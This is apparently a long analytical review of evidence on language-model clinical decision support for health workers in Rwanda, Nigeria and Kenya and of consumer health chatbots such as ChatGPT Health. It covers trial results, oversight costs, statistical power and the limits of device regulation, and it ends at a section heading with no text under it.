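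The Rwandan scores therefore offer little reassurance to a clinic without a reliable connection. It would need a model like *Aletheia* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model for health workers in sub-Saharan Africa that runs offline on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. In a test of ten cases, Aletheia's first suggestion was correct in eight, and its top three included the correct diagnosis in all ten. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from 72% to 100%. Its developers are planning a study with patients. Most of the local models in the Hausa study date from 2024, so newer small models may well do better, but they would need to be tested in Hausa.

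Gabriel and colleagues conclude from their results that buyers should not rely on a model below the frontier for clinical guidance in a language until someone has tested that class of model in that language. This seems right, but four answers are too few to justify exempting frontier models.

### What local adaptation changes

National drug policy is the easiest part of local adaptation to write down. Nigeria's malaria guidance requires a positive test before treatment and names artemisinin-based combinations as the first choice. For falciparum malaria, the most dangerous kind, it forbids chloroquine and artemisinin tablets taken alone. A developer can put these rules in the model's instructions or have the software search the guideline before it answers. The list of forbidden statements that Gabriel and colleagues attached to each question would also make a useful automatic check. Someone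 has to keep the rules and lists current. Even the Hausa study still has reminders in its reference list to verify the edition and year of the three Nigerian guidelines.

Questions about traditional remedies are harder to answer because tone matters as well as content. In the Hausa study, answers were meant to steer people towards effective treatment without dismissing them for asking. The study's question about sickle cell disease called the remedy *agbo*, which is a Yoruba word, and the models' answers showed signs of confusion. Yoruba and Hausa are both major Nigerian languages, so a team that adapts a tool to Nigeria can still use a word from the wrong language.

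A tool also needs information about where a patient can go. Rwandan health workers use a national decision tree, on paper or in a phone app, to help decide whom to refer to a health facility. Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, argue that its fixed questions may miss unusual illnesses. A language model could help with these cases, but if it only advises "find the nearest mental health service", the health worker still has to find one. A properly adapted tool would name the service and show whether it is open.

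Software can follow local care pathways without a language model. CHW Central summarises a study of a phone-based screening tool for community health workers in Rwanda. The tool guided them through symptom checks for illnesses such as malaria, pneumonia and tuberculosis and helped them decide whether to treat or refer patients. After its introduction, referrals to health facilities fell by about 24%, and workers said it made their jobs easier. The fall is a good result if the patients who stayed in the community recovered, as the summary suggests many did, but other changes over the same period could also have contributed to it.

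Speech recognition is another source of errors. The Rwandan health workers spoke their questions, and software transcribed the recordings. Linguists checked the transcripts against the recordings and corrected them before any model received them, so the study tested models only on clean text. A health worker in a noisy place would have no linguist to correct a misheard dose. The linguists also reviewed the machine translations into English and left only 586 of the first 2,784 unchanged. After the team switched to GPT-4o, the linguists left about 96% unchanged.

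Speech is still the obvious choice for people without a computer. *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (PATH, 2025) describes a toll-free line that community health workers in Nigeria can call with questions about diagnosis and treatment. PATH, a global health charity, began testing the line in mid-2025 with the social enterprise Viamo.

Another approach is to start with an existing product and have local clinicians find its faults. Resolve to Save Lives' *45 Rwandan Clinicians Are Helping Shape Medical AI for Low-Resource Setting* describes a pilot in which clinicians rate the answers of OpenEvidence, an American tool for doctors, and flag its shortcomings so that the company can adapt it. Doctors can catch a recommendation for a drug that no local pharmacy stocks, but they are less likely to notice what a community health worker with a few weeks' training would misunderstand.

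### Who writes the questions and marks the answers

PATH's *Large language models for health equity* argues that existing models lean towards the illnesses and protocols of North America and Europe, and reports that PATH and its partners are building sets of local questions and answers in Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. The language in *KinyaMed* (2026), a collection of Kinyarwanda medical text, is probably good, because a native speaker wrote the basic phrases and could overrule the author's drafts. However, the paper states that no clinician has reviewed any of the text.

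The Rwandan study had medically qualified raters and real questions from health workers, but it relied on the raters' judgement of what a good answer was. The Hausa study used written national rules but had no clinicians to apply them. A health ministry could combine the two approaches for a strong test, using questions from its own health workers, an answer key based on its own guidelines, and raters who are clinicians and speak the language. Rwanda already has much of what it needs. Rutunda and colleagues gave the full set of questions to the Rwanda Biomedical Centre, which runs health programmes for the ministry, and published only the rated sample. The ministry could therefore test new models on the unpublished questions, which their developers would not have seen.

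HealthBench, an international test that OpenAI published in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 scoring criteria from 262 physicians in 60 countries. Gabriel and colleagues report a criticism, without naming its source, that these criteria can carry regional assumptions and that Western requirements stand out elsewhere. This is plausible, since a criterion that rewards sending a patient for a same-day scan, for example, would penalise sensible advice in a district with no scanner.

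Williams and colleagues found that the automatic marking in such tests may also work less well in other settings. The HealthBench team had reported that a model could mark answers as well as physicians on all 34 criteria it checked. On the Rwandan answers, the best of five AI judges, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the human raters on only 4 of the 11 qualities. Part of the difference may come from the marking schemes, since HealthBench markers judge whether an answer meets a specific requirement, while markers using the Rwandan scheme score broad qualities such as "logical reasoning" from 1 to 5. The doctors also disagreed considerably with one another, with an average kappa of 0.32. The AI judges' failure to detect demographic bias is harder to explain this way. They gave almost every answer a perfect score on this quality, while the Rwandan doctors saw bias in some.

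### The cost of checking every answer

A ministry concerned about safety might want a clinician to check everything the tool tells a health worker. Rutunda and colleagues roughly estimated the cost. They had paid their raters US$9.17 per assessment, and assumed that routine checks could cost a tenth of that, about 92 cents. If each of Rwanda's 60,000 community health workers asks one question every working day, 250 days a year, checking all 15 million answers would cost nearly US$14 million, in line with the paper's figure of over US$13 million. With the 58,000 workers reported in allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), the cost would be about US$13.3 million.

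| Step | Cost per answer | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| A model answers in Kinyarwanda | US$0.0044 | US$66,000 |
| An AI judge checks the answer (Claude Opus 4.1) | US$0.12 | US$1.8 million |
| A clinician checks it at a tenth of the study's rate | US$0.92 | US$13.8 million |
| A clinician checks it at the study's full rate | US$9.17 | US$138 million |

Even at the reduced rate, checking an answer costs about 200 times as much as producing it. Rwanda would also struggle to find enough clinicians to do the checking. At three minutes each, 15 million checks would take 750,000 hours, the full-time work of more than 400 clinicians. Africanews' *Rwanda to test AI powered technology in clinics* (2026) reports that the country has one health worker per 1,000 patients, against a recommended four. Taking several hundred clinicians away from patients to read chatbot answers would be hard to justify.

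Checking a sample is more realistic than checking every answer. Reviewing one answer in a hundred at the study's full rate would cost about US$1.4 million a year. This would show whether quality was slipping, for instance after a vendor replaced the model, but 99 of every 100 dangerous answers would still reach health workers unreviewed. An AI judge could select the answers for clinicians to review, though this would help more with omissions than with bias. Follow-up questions would raise all of these costs, because the estimate assumes each worker has only one exchange a day.

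### Horizon 1000

The oversight problem may soon become practical. In January, OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) announced that the company and the Gates Foundation would commit US$50 million in funding, technology and technical support, aiming to reach 1,000 primary care clinics in Africa and their surrounding communities by 2028. The programme begins in Rwanda, where Africanews reported a first test in more than 50 clinics. According to Medical Device Network's *Gates Foundation and OpenAI forge $50m AI health partnership in Africa*, Rwanda's technology minister said at the time that the country would create decision support for its more than 60,000 community health workers. The US$50 million covers two years and is also meant to cover Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria. Checking every answer in Rwanda alone would take more than half of each year's share.

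Horizon 1000's progress is hard to judge from outside because neither partner appears to have published results or a count of clinics reached. In July 2026, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), a list of Gates-funded projects in the country, still described it as a plan that starts with a Rwandan pilot. The foundation has meanwhile increased its funding for AI. *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026) reports that it will spend at least US$1 billion over two years on AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers. Its chief executive, Mark Suzman, said efficiencies from AI cannot make up for the billions governments have cut from global health.

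The Gates Foundation also paid for the Rwandan study, in which two of the five models came from OpenAI. According to the paper, the funder had no role in the design, analysis or decision to publish. Still, it would be good for someone without a stake in the programme to evaluate what happens in the clinics.

### When the alternative is little or no care

The main argument for using these tools before the evidence is complete is that many people have no good alternative. OpenAI puts the shortage of health workers in sub-Saharan Africa at about 5.6 million, and Aletheia's developers cite one physician per 25,000 patients in Uganda. Where a patient would otherwise see nobody, a model that is usually right could save lives, and every year of further testing delays that help. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* adds that many front-line staff in the region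 have short training and lack mentors. It suggests that a model could partly make up for this, but says that evidence on safety and local fit remains scarce.

This argument is strongest where there is no care. A Rwandan community health worker has some training, a decision tree and a health centre to refer patients to, so the fair comparison is between the worker with and without the tool. Rutunda and colleagues instead compared models with doctors and nurses on an imagined advice line. Bad advice can also be worse than none. For example, if a child with malaria can no longer drink, a mother with no phone may set off for the hospital at once, while one who gets a reassuring answer may wait until morning.

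High ratings for written answers do not measure patient outcomes. Rwanda's field study gets closer to real care. Menon and colleagues planned to record 800 consultations in two districts, translate the transcripts into English by machine and have GPT-4 decide whether to refer each patient. Panels of doctors would then compare its decisions with the health workers' own. This would show how a model performs on messy conversations, but the protocol excludes emergencies, where a wrong decision matters most. It also tests GPT-4 on translated English, although PATH promised evidence on models prompted in languages like Kinyarwanda in *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* (2025). PATH expected results in September 2025, but more than a year later the team does not appear to have published any.

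Health workers in the study never see the model's output, so it cannot harm anyone. But the study cannot show whether the tool would help them, because some workers would ignore good advice and others would follow bad advice.

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers in Nigeria drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a model. They changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients and liked the advice. Academic physicians who read a selection of the notes preferred the assisted plans, but physicians who had examined and treated the same patients on site saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. The health workers were only slightly more likely to follow a recommendation when the on-site physician would have agreed with it than when the physician would not have.

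Like the academic reviewers, the doctors in the Rwandan study judged text about patients they had never met. Abaluck and colleagues conclude that this kind of support is not yet a public health priority in poorer countries. Patients' recovery is a better test than the opinion of either group of physicians. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomised trial in Kenya in which help from a model did not significantly reduce treatment failures.

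## A randomised trial in Kenyan clinics

The Kenyan trial tested AI Consult, a tool that checks a clinician's notes while the patient is still at the clinic. Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built it with its electronic records supplier. Researchers have evaluated first the records the tool helps to produce and then patients' outcomes, so it is a useful case for asking how far a model's test performance translates into benefits for patients.

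Models do far better than Kenyan doctors on written cases. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, family physicians rated answers to 507 cases written by Kenyan nurses. For agreement with medical guidelines, 51 doctors averaged 2.86 out of 5 and five models averaged between 4.25 and 4.72. The doctors wrote their answers by hand, and 27 of them had less than a year's experience. They had also helped to remove incomplete cases beforehand. In a clinic, someone also has to take the patient's history, decide how to use the model's advice and persuade the patient to follow it.

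### How AI Consult works

Clinical officers see most of Penda's patients. After three years of training and a year's internship, they diagnose and prescribe on their own. Each time an officer finishes a field in the record, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with a summary of Kenyan guidelines. The reply is a colour. Green means no concern, yellow shows a bell that the officer may open or ignore, and red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer can then change the plan or leave it as it is.

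NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Clinical officer Vyonne Njeri thought he had a cold until the tool showed a yellow alert for his fast heart rate. Njeri listened to his heart, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri finds about half of the tool's recommendations helpful.

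An earlier version of the tool gave advice only when officers pressed a button. Penda's quality team rated 99 of that version's answers and found none unsafe. A panel of physicians later reviewed 1,469 records for *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* and found actively harmful advice in 115, or 7.8%. At that rate, the chance of finding no harmful answer among 99 would be below one in a thousand. Either the two groups used different standards or the tool's answers changed between the reviews. A regulator should be wary of accepting a deployer's own audit as proof of safety.

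### Fewer errors in the records

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of the current version of AI Consult during its introduction. From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. Officers with and without it handled nearly 40,000 visits in total. OpenAI recruited 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to read the notes of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. In visits after the first month, the physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult. That amounts to one treatment error avoided in every 14 visits, and implies that the physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

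The software alone achieved much less. In the first month, treatment errors fell by 4%, which could easily be chance. AI Consult also ran silently for the officers who could not see it, so Penda could measure the share of visits in each group that ended with a red warning unresolved. At first this share was 35–40% in both groups, which suggests that officers with the tool were often missing or ignoring the warnings. Penda then made the software faster, appointed colleagues as coaches and showed each officer how they ranked against their peers. The share fell to about 20% among officers with the tool and stayed near 40% among the others. A clinic that bought the same software without the coaching might get much less from it.

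The physicians agreed poorly on what counted as an error, with a kappa of 0.22 for treatment. Since they did not know which officers had the tool, their disagreement probably obscured the difference between the groups rather than created it. A more serious problem is that they judged care from the notes, and AI Consult prompts officers to write fuller notes. By the end of the trial, notes in the AI Consult group were about a fifth longer. An officer who asks about allergies but does not record the answer looks careless to a physician reading the note, so a reminder to record it can look like better care even if the care is the same.

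Patients' own reports showed no significant benefit. On follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, and about 60% of patients did not answer. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. In an opinion piece, *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*, the Kenyan surgeon Okumu (2026) warned against celebrating such results before the evidence was complete.

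### More failures, but a lower odds ratio

The trial began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that the researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. They counted a treatment failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14. Family physicians who did not know which group the patient was in then judged each reported event.

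Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of non-failures, and the odds ratio divides the odds with the tool by the odds without it. The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 1.08, but the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77. Because failures were rare, the adjusted ratio means roughly 23% fewer failures with the tool.

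The main text does not explain the reversal, but uneven groups are the likely cause. The Zimmerman clinic treated 23% of the patients in the AI Consult group and only 9% of those in the other group, while the Pipeline clinic treated 2% and 13%. If failures are more common at some clinics whoever is on duty, the group with more patients there will look worse. An invented example with two clinics shows how far this can go:

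| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A: failures | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic B: failures | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool prevents a quarter of the failures in each clinic, but the overall failure rate is higher with the tool because most of the patients in the tool group went to clinic A, where failures are more common. The trial's statistical model corrects for this by giving each clinic and each officer a separate underlying failure rate.

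The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it is still uncertain. There were only 196 failures, about 12 per clinic, which is little data for estimating how clinics differ. The individual estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, but the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so these 14 results are not independent confirmations.

News coverage gave different impressions of the result depending on which figures it used. NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, which would suggest to readers that the tool had probably helped a little. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave only the raw rates, 2.2% and 2.0%, which would suggest that the tool had, if anything, done slight harm.

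### What "no significant difference" leaves open

The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with roughly anything from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. Because this range includes 1, which would mean no effect, the result is not statistically significant. The p-value was 0.13, which means that if the tool had no effect, about one trial in eight would show a difference at least this large.

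The trial's best estimate was that AI Consult led to five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. This makes it unlikely that the tool halves treatment failures, which is the effect the trial was planned to detect. A smaller benefit remains quite possible and could be worth having at four cents a patient.

The same caution applies to safety. Fourteen patients with the tool and 17 without it died or were hospitalised, and reviewers linked none of these events to AI Consult. But the interval for the ratio between the two groups runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the trial could not rule out a near doubling of these events with the tool. The paper describes the tool as safe in its abstract but acknowledges in its discussion that the trial could not settle the question of rare harms.

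Several things may have hidden a benefit. Penda already audits its clinicians and had raised adherence to guidelines above 90% with an older rule-based system, so there was less to improve than in an ordinary clinic. Officers in the two groups also worked side by side and could share what they had learnt. Penda has only a little over 100 clinical officers, so some in the group without AI Consult had probably used it for weeks in the earlier study. That study found that officers learn from it, as the share of visits in which their first alert was red fell from 45% to 35%.

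### How many patients would settle it

Suppose the tool really reduces failures from 2.0% to 1.8%. The usual formula for the number of patients needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With 0.020 and 0.018, the answer is about 73,000. The difference between the rates enters as a square, so an effect half as large needs about four times as many patients.

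That figure is right only if patients' outcomes are independent. Patients who see the same officer tend to have similar outcomes, because a careless officer affects all of them, so each additional patient adds less information. The trial's planners allowed for this by multiplying the figure by 1.5, assuming about 90 patients per officer. The table applies their assumption to three possible effects.

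| Fall in failures | Patients per group, if independent | After allowing for clustering | Officers per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 3,500 | 39 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 16,200 | 180 |
| 2.0% to 1.8% | 73,000 | 110,000 | 1,220 |

The middle row is close to the benefit that the trial estimated. Confirming it would take a trial three to four times as large. Detecting the smallest effect would take many more officers, and running the trial at Penda for longer would not be enough. On the planners' assumption, 50 officers per group can never provide as much information as 9,000 independent patients, because treating more patients does not average out the differences between officers.

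Bilal Mateen, a co-author at PATH, the charity that sponsored the trial, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The team decided against extending the trial. A large public programme might enrol that many people more easily. If Horizon 1000 reaches its 1,000 clinics, for example, it could introduce its tools to clinics in random order and compare those that have them with those still waiting.

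### Better plans on paper

The trial did find clear improvements in the records. Physicians rated 2,000 consultations, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the completeness of the notes and the treatment plan were each about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult. If half of the plans reached a given standard without the tool, odds 1.7 times as high would raise that share to 63%, an increase of about a quarter rather than 70%.

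The effect on actual treatment is less clear. The researchers found no significant difference in the correct use of antibiotics for fever, the misuse of malaria drugs, or the treatment of high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient, which more than covered the four cents for the model, though not necessarily the other costs of running the system. Officers could copy AI Consult's suggestions into the record, so a good plan in the notes may be partly the model's text. Such a plan also does not prove that the officer explained it to the patient.

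The physicians also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. They rated 91.8% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.0% neutral, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians considered 71.6% of the officers' responses unjustified. Only 42 pieces of advice were unsafe or inappropriate, so in most of the 716 unjustified cases the officers had presumably ignored good advice or followed only part of it.

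That judgement was also based on records. An officer may have had a good reason that they did not record, such as that the patient could not afford the test or had already taken the drug without success. Checking this would require a second clinician who had seen the patient.

### A second examination in Kano

Abaluck and colleagues had such a clinician for each of the 660 patients in their study at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. The on-site physicians compared the health workers' plans from before and after the model's advice without being told which was which. The researchers also offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them. The health workers' plans were never carried out, so the study measured the quality of decisions, not patients' recovery.

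The physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the advice lowered this by 0.9 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The advice reduced the share of plans with a missing medicine from 38% to about 36%, but health workers ordered more tests that the physicians thought useless.

The laboratory results are consistent with this. Of the patients with a test result, 49 had signs of anaemia. The health workers had ordered an anaemia test for 4 of them before the model's advice and for 5 after it, although they ordered 27 more anaemia tests in total. The physicians ordered the test for only 4 of the 49, so their judgement is not a perfect standard either. After the advice, the health workers dropped 30 unnecessary malaria tests and one that would have been positive. In that case, the model had recommended confirming a positive test before treatment, but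 the health worker deleted the test and kept the prescription.

The academic physicians reviewed 59 selected patients from their notes alone. They found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the rate was 16 percentage points lower in the revised plans. For the same patients, the on-site physicians found a drop of under 4 points, which was not statistically significant. Much of the disagreement seems to concern high blood pressure, which the model often advised health workers to treat. The academics may have been right that treatment prevents strokes years later, or the on-site physicians may have known that patients who came about something else, such as a sore knee, would not keep taking the tablets.

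The Kano results make it harder to take Penda's better records as proof of better care. They do not rule out better care at Penda, because the tools, staff and diseases were different, and Penda had spent months refining its alerts and coaching its officers.

### Rules that rely on a human in charge

Many rules for medical software, including the international risk categories, treat the clinician as a safeguard. This makes sense if clinicians tend to reject bad advice and accept good advice.

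Health workers in Kano barely distinguished helpful recommendations from harmful ones. The model made nearly four recommendations per patient, and the workers followed 37% of those that would have brought their plan closer to the physician's and 34% of those that would have moved it further away. At Penda, 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations from the earlier version of AI Consult ended up wholly or partly in the final notes, though the reviewers found no patient who was hurt as a result. The clinicians stopped the other 48, which a fully automatic system would have let through. But a rule that only requires a human to make the final decision does not ensure that the human will catch the errors.

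An obvious response is to press clinicians to follow the advice more often, as Penda did with its rankings. Judged by the Kenyan panel's ratings, this would help, since over 90% of the red-alert advice was sound. Judged by the on-site physicians in Kano, it might achieve little, because about a third of the model's recommendations there led away from the physician's plan. A regulator would need to know which of these findings applies to a particular tool before encouraging compliance.

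*From model failure to system harm* argues that monitoring should track the model's output, the clinician's response and the patient's outcome separately. A regulator could make this a condition of approval by requiring the manufacturer to report how often the advice is harmful, how often users act on harmful advice and how often they dismiss good advice. Penda already logs every alert and whether the officer resolved it, so much of the data would be easy to collect. Clinicians would still have to review a sample of cases, preferably including some patients they had examined themselves.

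### Would a newer model do better?

GPT-4o was already behind OpenAI's best models when the trial ended, and the company has released several generations since. The exact version used is also uncertain. The paper lists the May 2025 release, but the trial started in April 2025. Either the model changed partway through or the date is a mistake, perhaps for May 2024, when GPT-4o first came out.

Newer models do better on written tests. OpenAI reports that scores on HealthBench, its own test, doubled between GPT-4o and o3, and o3 had the highest ratings on most qualities in the Kenyan written cases. A newer model would probably give unsafe advice less often, and it might raise fewer pointless alerts, which would give officers more reason to read the alerts. But officers could still ignore its warnings, and its advice would still depend on what they write down. When Abaluck and colleagues gave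 their model the physicians' observations instead of the health workers', its advice on tests improved, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that led away from the physician's plan.

The Penda paper cites two other randomised trials from 2026, one of a chatbot that supports primary care and one of a chatbot that helps patients move from primary care to a specialist. It is unclear whether anyone has run a trial like Penda's with a newer model. Nearly a year passed between the last enrolment and publication, so trial results will usually be for a model that its maker has already replaced. The trial also does not show how well a model would work in other languages, because Kenyan clinicians keep their records in English.

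### Approvals and consent

Both Kenyan studies had approval from the ethics committee of Amref Health Africa, a health charity, and permission from the national research commission and the counties involved. The 2025 study also had approval from the health ministry and the Digital Health Agency. Its patients had signed Penda's general consent form, which covers follow-up calls and research on data without names. The committee decided this was enough because Penda was introducing the tool as part of its ordinary work and the researchers used data that Penda collected anyway. The patient had agreed to the form in about 78% of eligible visits.

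Officers and patients in the trial gave written consent. The researchers told patients that an AI tool would assist clinicians, but not which group they were in. Patients in the Kano study also gave informed consent, and ethics committees at Yale University and in Kano State approved that study.

No device regulator approved AI Consult. Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board, which regulates medical devices, decided that the tool fell outside its remit, for reasons the trial paper does not give. The tool suggests diagnoses and treatments for individual patients, which would normally count as a medical purpose under the international definition. Ethics committees oversee research, so their approval does not cover the tool's routine use or a change of model after a study ends.

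In the first month of the 2025 study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which AI Consult had produced red alerts recommending oxygen. The alerts were not displaying reliably at that stage, and Korom and colleagues could not tell whether the officer had seen them. Penda reviewed the case through its own safety system. If AI Consult had been regulated as a medical device, its manufacturer would normally also have had to report the display fault to the regulator, because it might have contributed to the death.

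## Consumer health chatbots and the edge of device law

At Penda, a clinical officer stood between the model and the patient, but most people who ask a chatbot about their health use it without a clinician. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people a day were consulting ChatGPT for health advice when OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. The product can read a user's medical records and explain a test result, but OpenAI states that it is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. That statement is important because device law generally does not apply to a product without a medical purpose.

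### What OpenAI offers, and where

According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), ChatGPT Health began as a separate space inside ChatGPT where users could connect fitness apps and, in the US only, their medical records. They could ask how their cholesterol was changing, what to raise at an appointment or which insurance suited them. OpenAI admitted a small group from a waitlist and excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. The launch page doesn't explain the exclusion. Device law may have played a part, but privacy law may have too, so the exclusion is weak evidence that device rules keep such products out.

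In July, OpenAI opened the product to all American adults and let ChatGPT draw on connected health data in any conversation, if the user allows it. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) explains the second change by noting that people with early access had held more than 70% of their health conversations outside the separate space. The current help page, OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, shows that the terms have since changed again.

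| | January 2026 | July 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | A small group from a waitlist, outside the EEA, Switzerland and the UK | US adults | US users, including teenagers unless a linked parent turns it off |
| Where ChatGPT uses connected health data | In the separate space | In any conversation | In any conversation |
| Default permission | User must connect each app | ChatGPT asks before using the data | "Allow low-risk actions" |
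| May OpenAI train models on chats that use the data? | No | No, whatever the user's settings | Depends on the user's general training setting |

OpenAI still does not train its models on the synced records themselves.

These limits apply to the connected data. Anyone who can open ChatGPT, in Berlin or Lagos, can ask it about a lump or a feverish child without connecting anything, in any language the model can handle. Anthropic also lets subscribers connect laboratory results and health records to Claude. *Health Care Without the Hospital*, a review by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, notes that both OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms rule out diagnosis and treatment as intended uses.

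### How "information" stays outside device law

The uses OpenAI lists are similar to those of a health handbook, namely explaining, summarising, preparing and spotting patterns. If a user reads an explanation of a blood result and decides to skip the appointment, OpenAI can reply that the decision was the user's and that it had told people to consult a professional. Even if a million users did the same, that alone would not change the company's stated purpose.

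Whether a chatbot is classed as a medical device or as general information also affects how its languages are regulated. A regulator can ask a device's manufacturer for evidence in each language on the device's label. The maker of a chatbot that offers general information has no such list, so it can offer answers in Hausa without showing that they are as safe as the English ones.

Some of OpenAI's other statements about the product are in tension with the disclaimer. On its launch page, OpenAI credits more than 260 physicians with shaping, among other things, how urgently the model encourages people to see a clinician, which is triage. On its help page, it promises unprompted updates when ChatGPT detects a new trend in a user's health data, which comes close to monitoring. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (Goldman, 2026) reports that an OpenAI executive at a launch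 preview described checking a prescribed antibiotic with ChatGPT. A regulator that counts promotional material towards intended purpose, as the British one does, could weigh that story against the disclaimer.

Some of this is done in good faith. A chatbot that discussed crushing chest pain without urging the user to call an ambulance would be dangerous, so any responsible maker trains its model to recognise urgency. As the model gets better at this, it becomes harder to claim that the product only provides information. But a regulator that treated every mention of urgency as triage would give makers a reason to leave out such warnings.

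### 1,298 people and ten scenarios

Whether the label matters in practice depends partly on what people do with the answers. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK up to two of ten short scenarios each, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home.

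When given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group did so in 47%, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*. Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to find where the right answer was lost.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
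|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 95% | 99% | 91% |
| Model, at some point in the conversation | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Participant's final answer | under 35% | under 35% | under 35% |

Part of the loss came from what people typed. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message left out information the model needed. The rest came after the models replied. They suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and participants were bad at picking the right one. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

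The result on courses of action is less dramatic but probably more important. The models alone chose correctly in only 56.3% of cases, so they were worse at this than the 94.9% figure suggests. Participants in all four groups were right about 43% of the time, so the chatbots did not measurably help or hurt people's decisions about where to seek care.

Bean and colleagues also tried cheaper tests that a company might prefer. Exam questions on the same conditions predicted users' scores poorly, and models sometimes scored above 80% where users scored below 20%. When a model played the patient in place of the participants, 57% of the actions chosen were correct, well above what real people achieved.

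The study has limits. Its models date from 2024, and its participants were paid £2.25 to act out a scenario, so they did not have the fear or pain that a real patient might feel. The control group also had a good source of information, since many of its members used the National Health Service's website. Someone whose language has no such site might gain more from a chatbot.

Better conversation with chatbots may not be enough to help people decide what care they need. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, 600 lay people judged how urgently a case needed care, then judged it again after reading finished advice from either ChatGPT or the symptom checker Ada, without having to describe any symptoms themselves. Accuracy rose from 53% to 65% with Ada but stayed at about 54% with ChatGPT, whose readers became less likely to recognise cases they could treat at home. Some people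 interviewed for the study trusted the symptom checker because it was an approved medical device. But Ada was also built for this one task, so its better result does not show that regulation made the difference.

Design seems to matter. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) gave 802 American adults either a chatbot that Google had built to prepare people for a doctor's visit or a plain chatbot on the same model. Clinicians who did not know which chatbot had been used judged that the purpose-built one fitted the person's health context in 98.9% of conversations, compared with 90.4% for the plain one. The clinicians' ratings had no significant correlation with the participants' own, which is a reason to distrust user satisfaction as evidence of quality. The study measured readiness for a visit and did not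 require participants to decide whether to see a doctor.

### The triage test of ChatGPT Health

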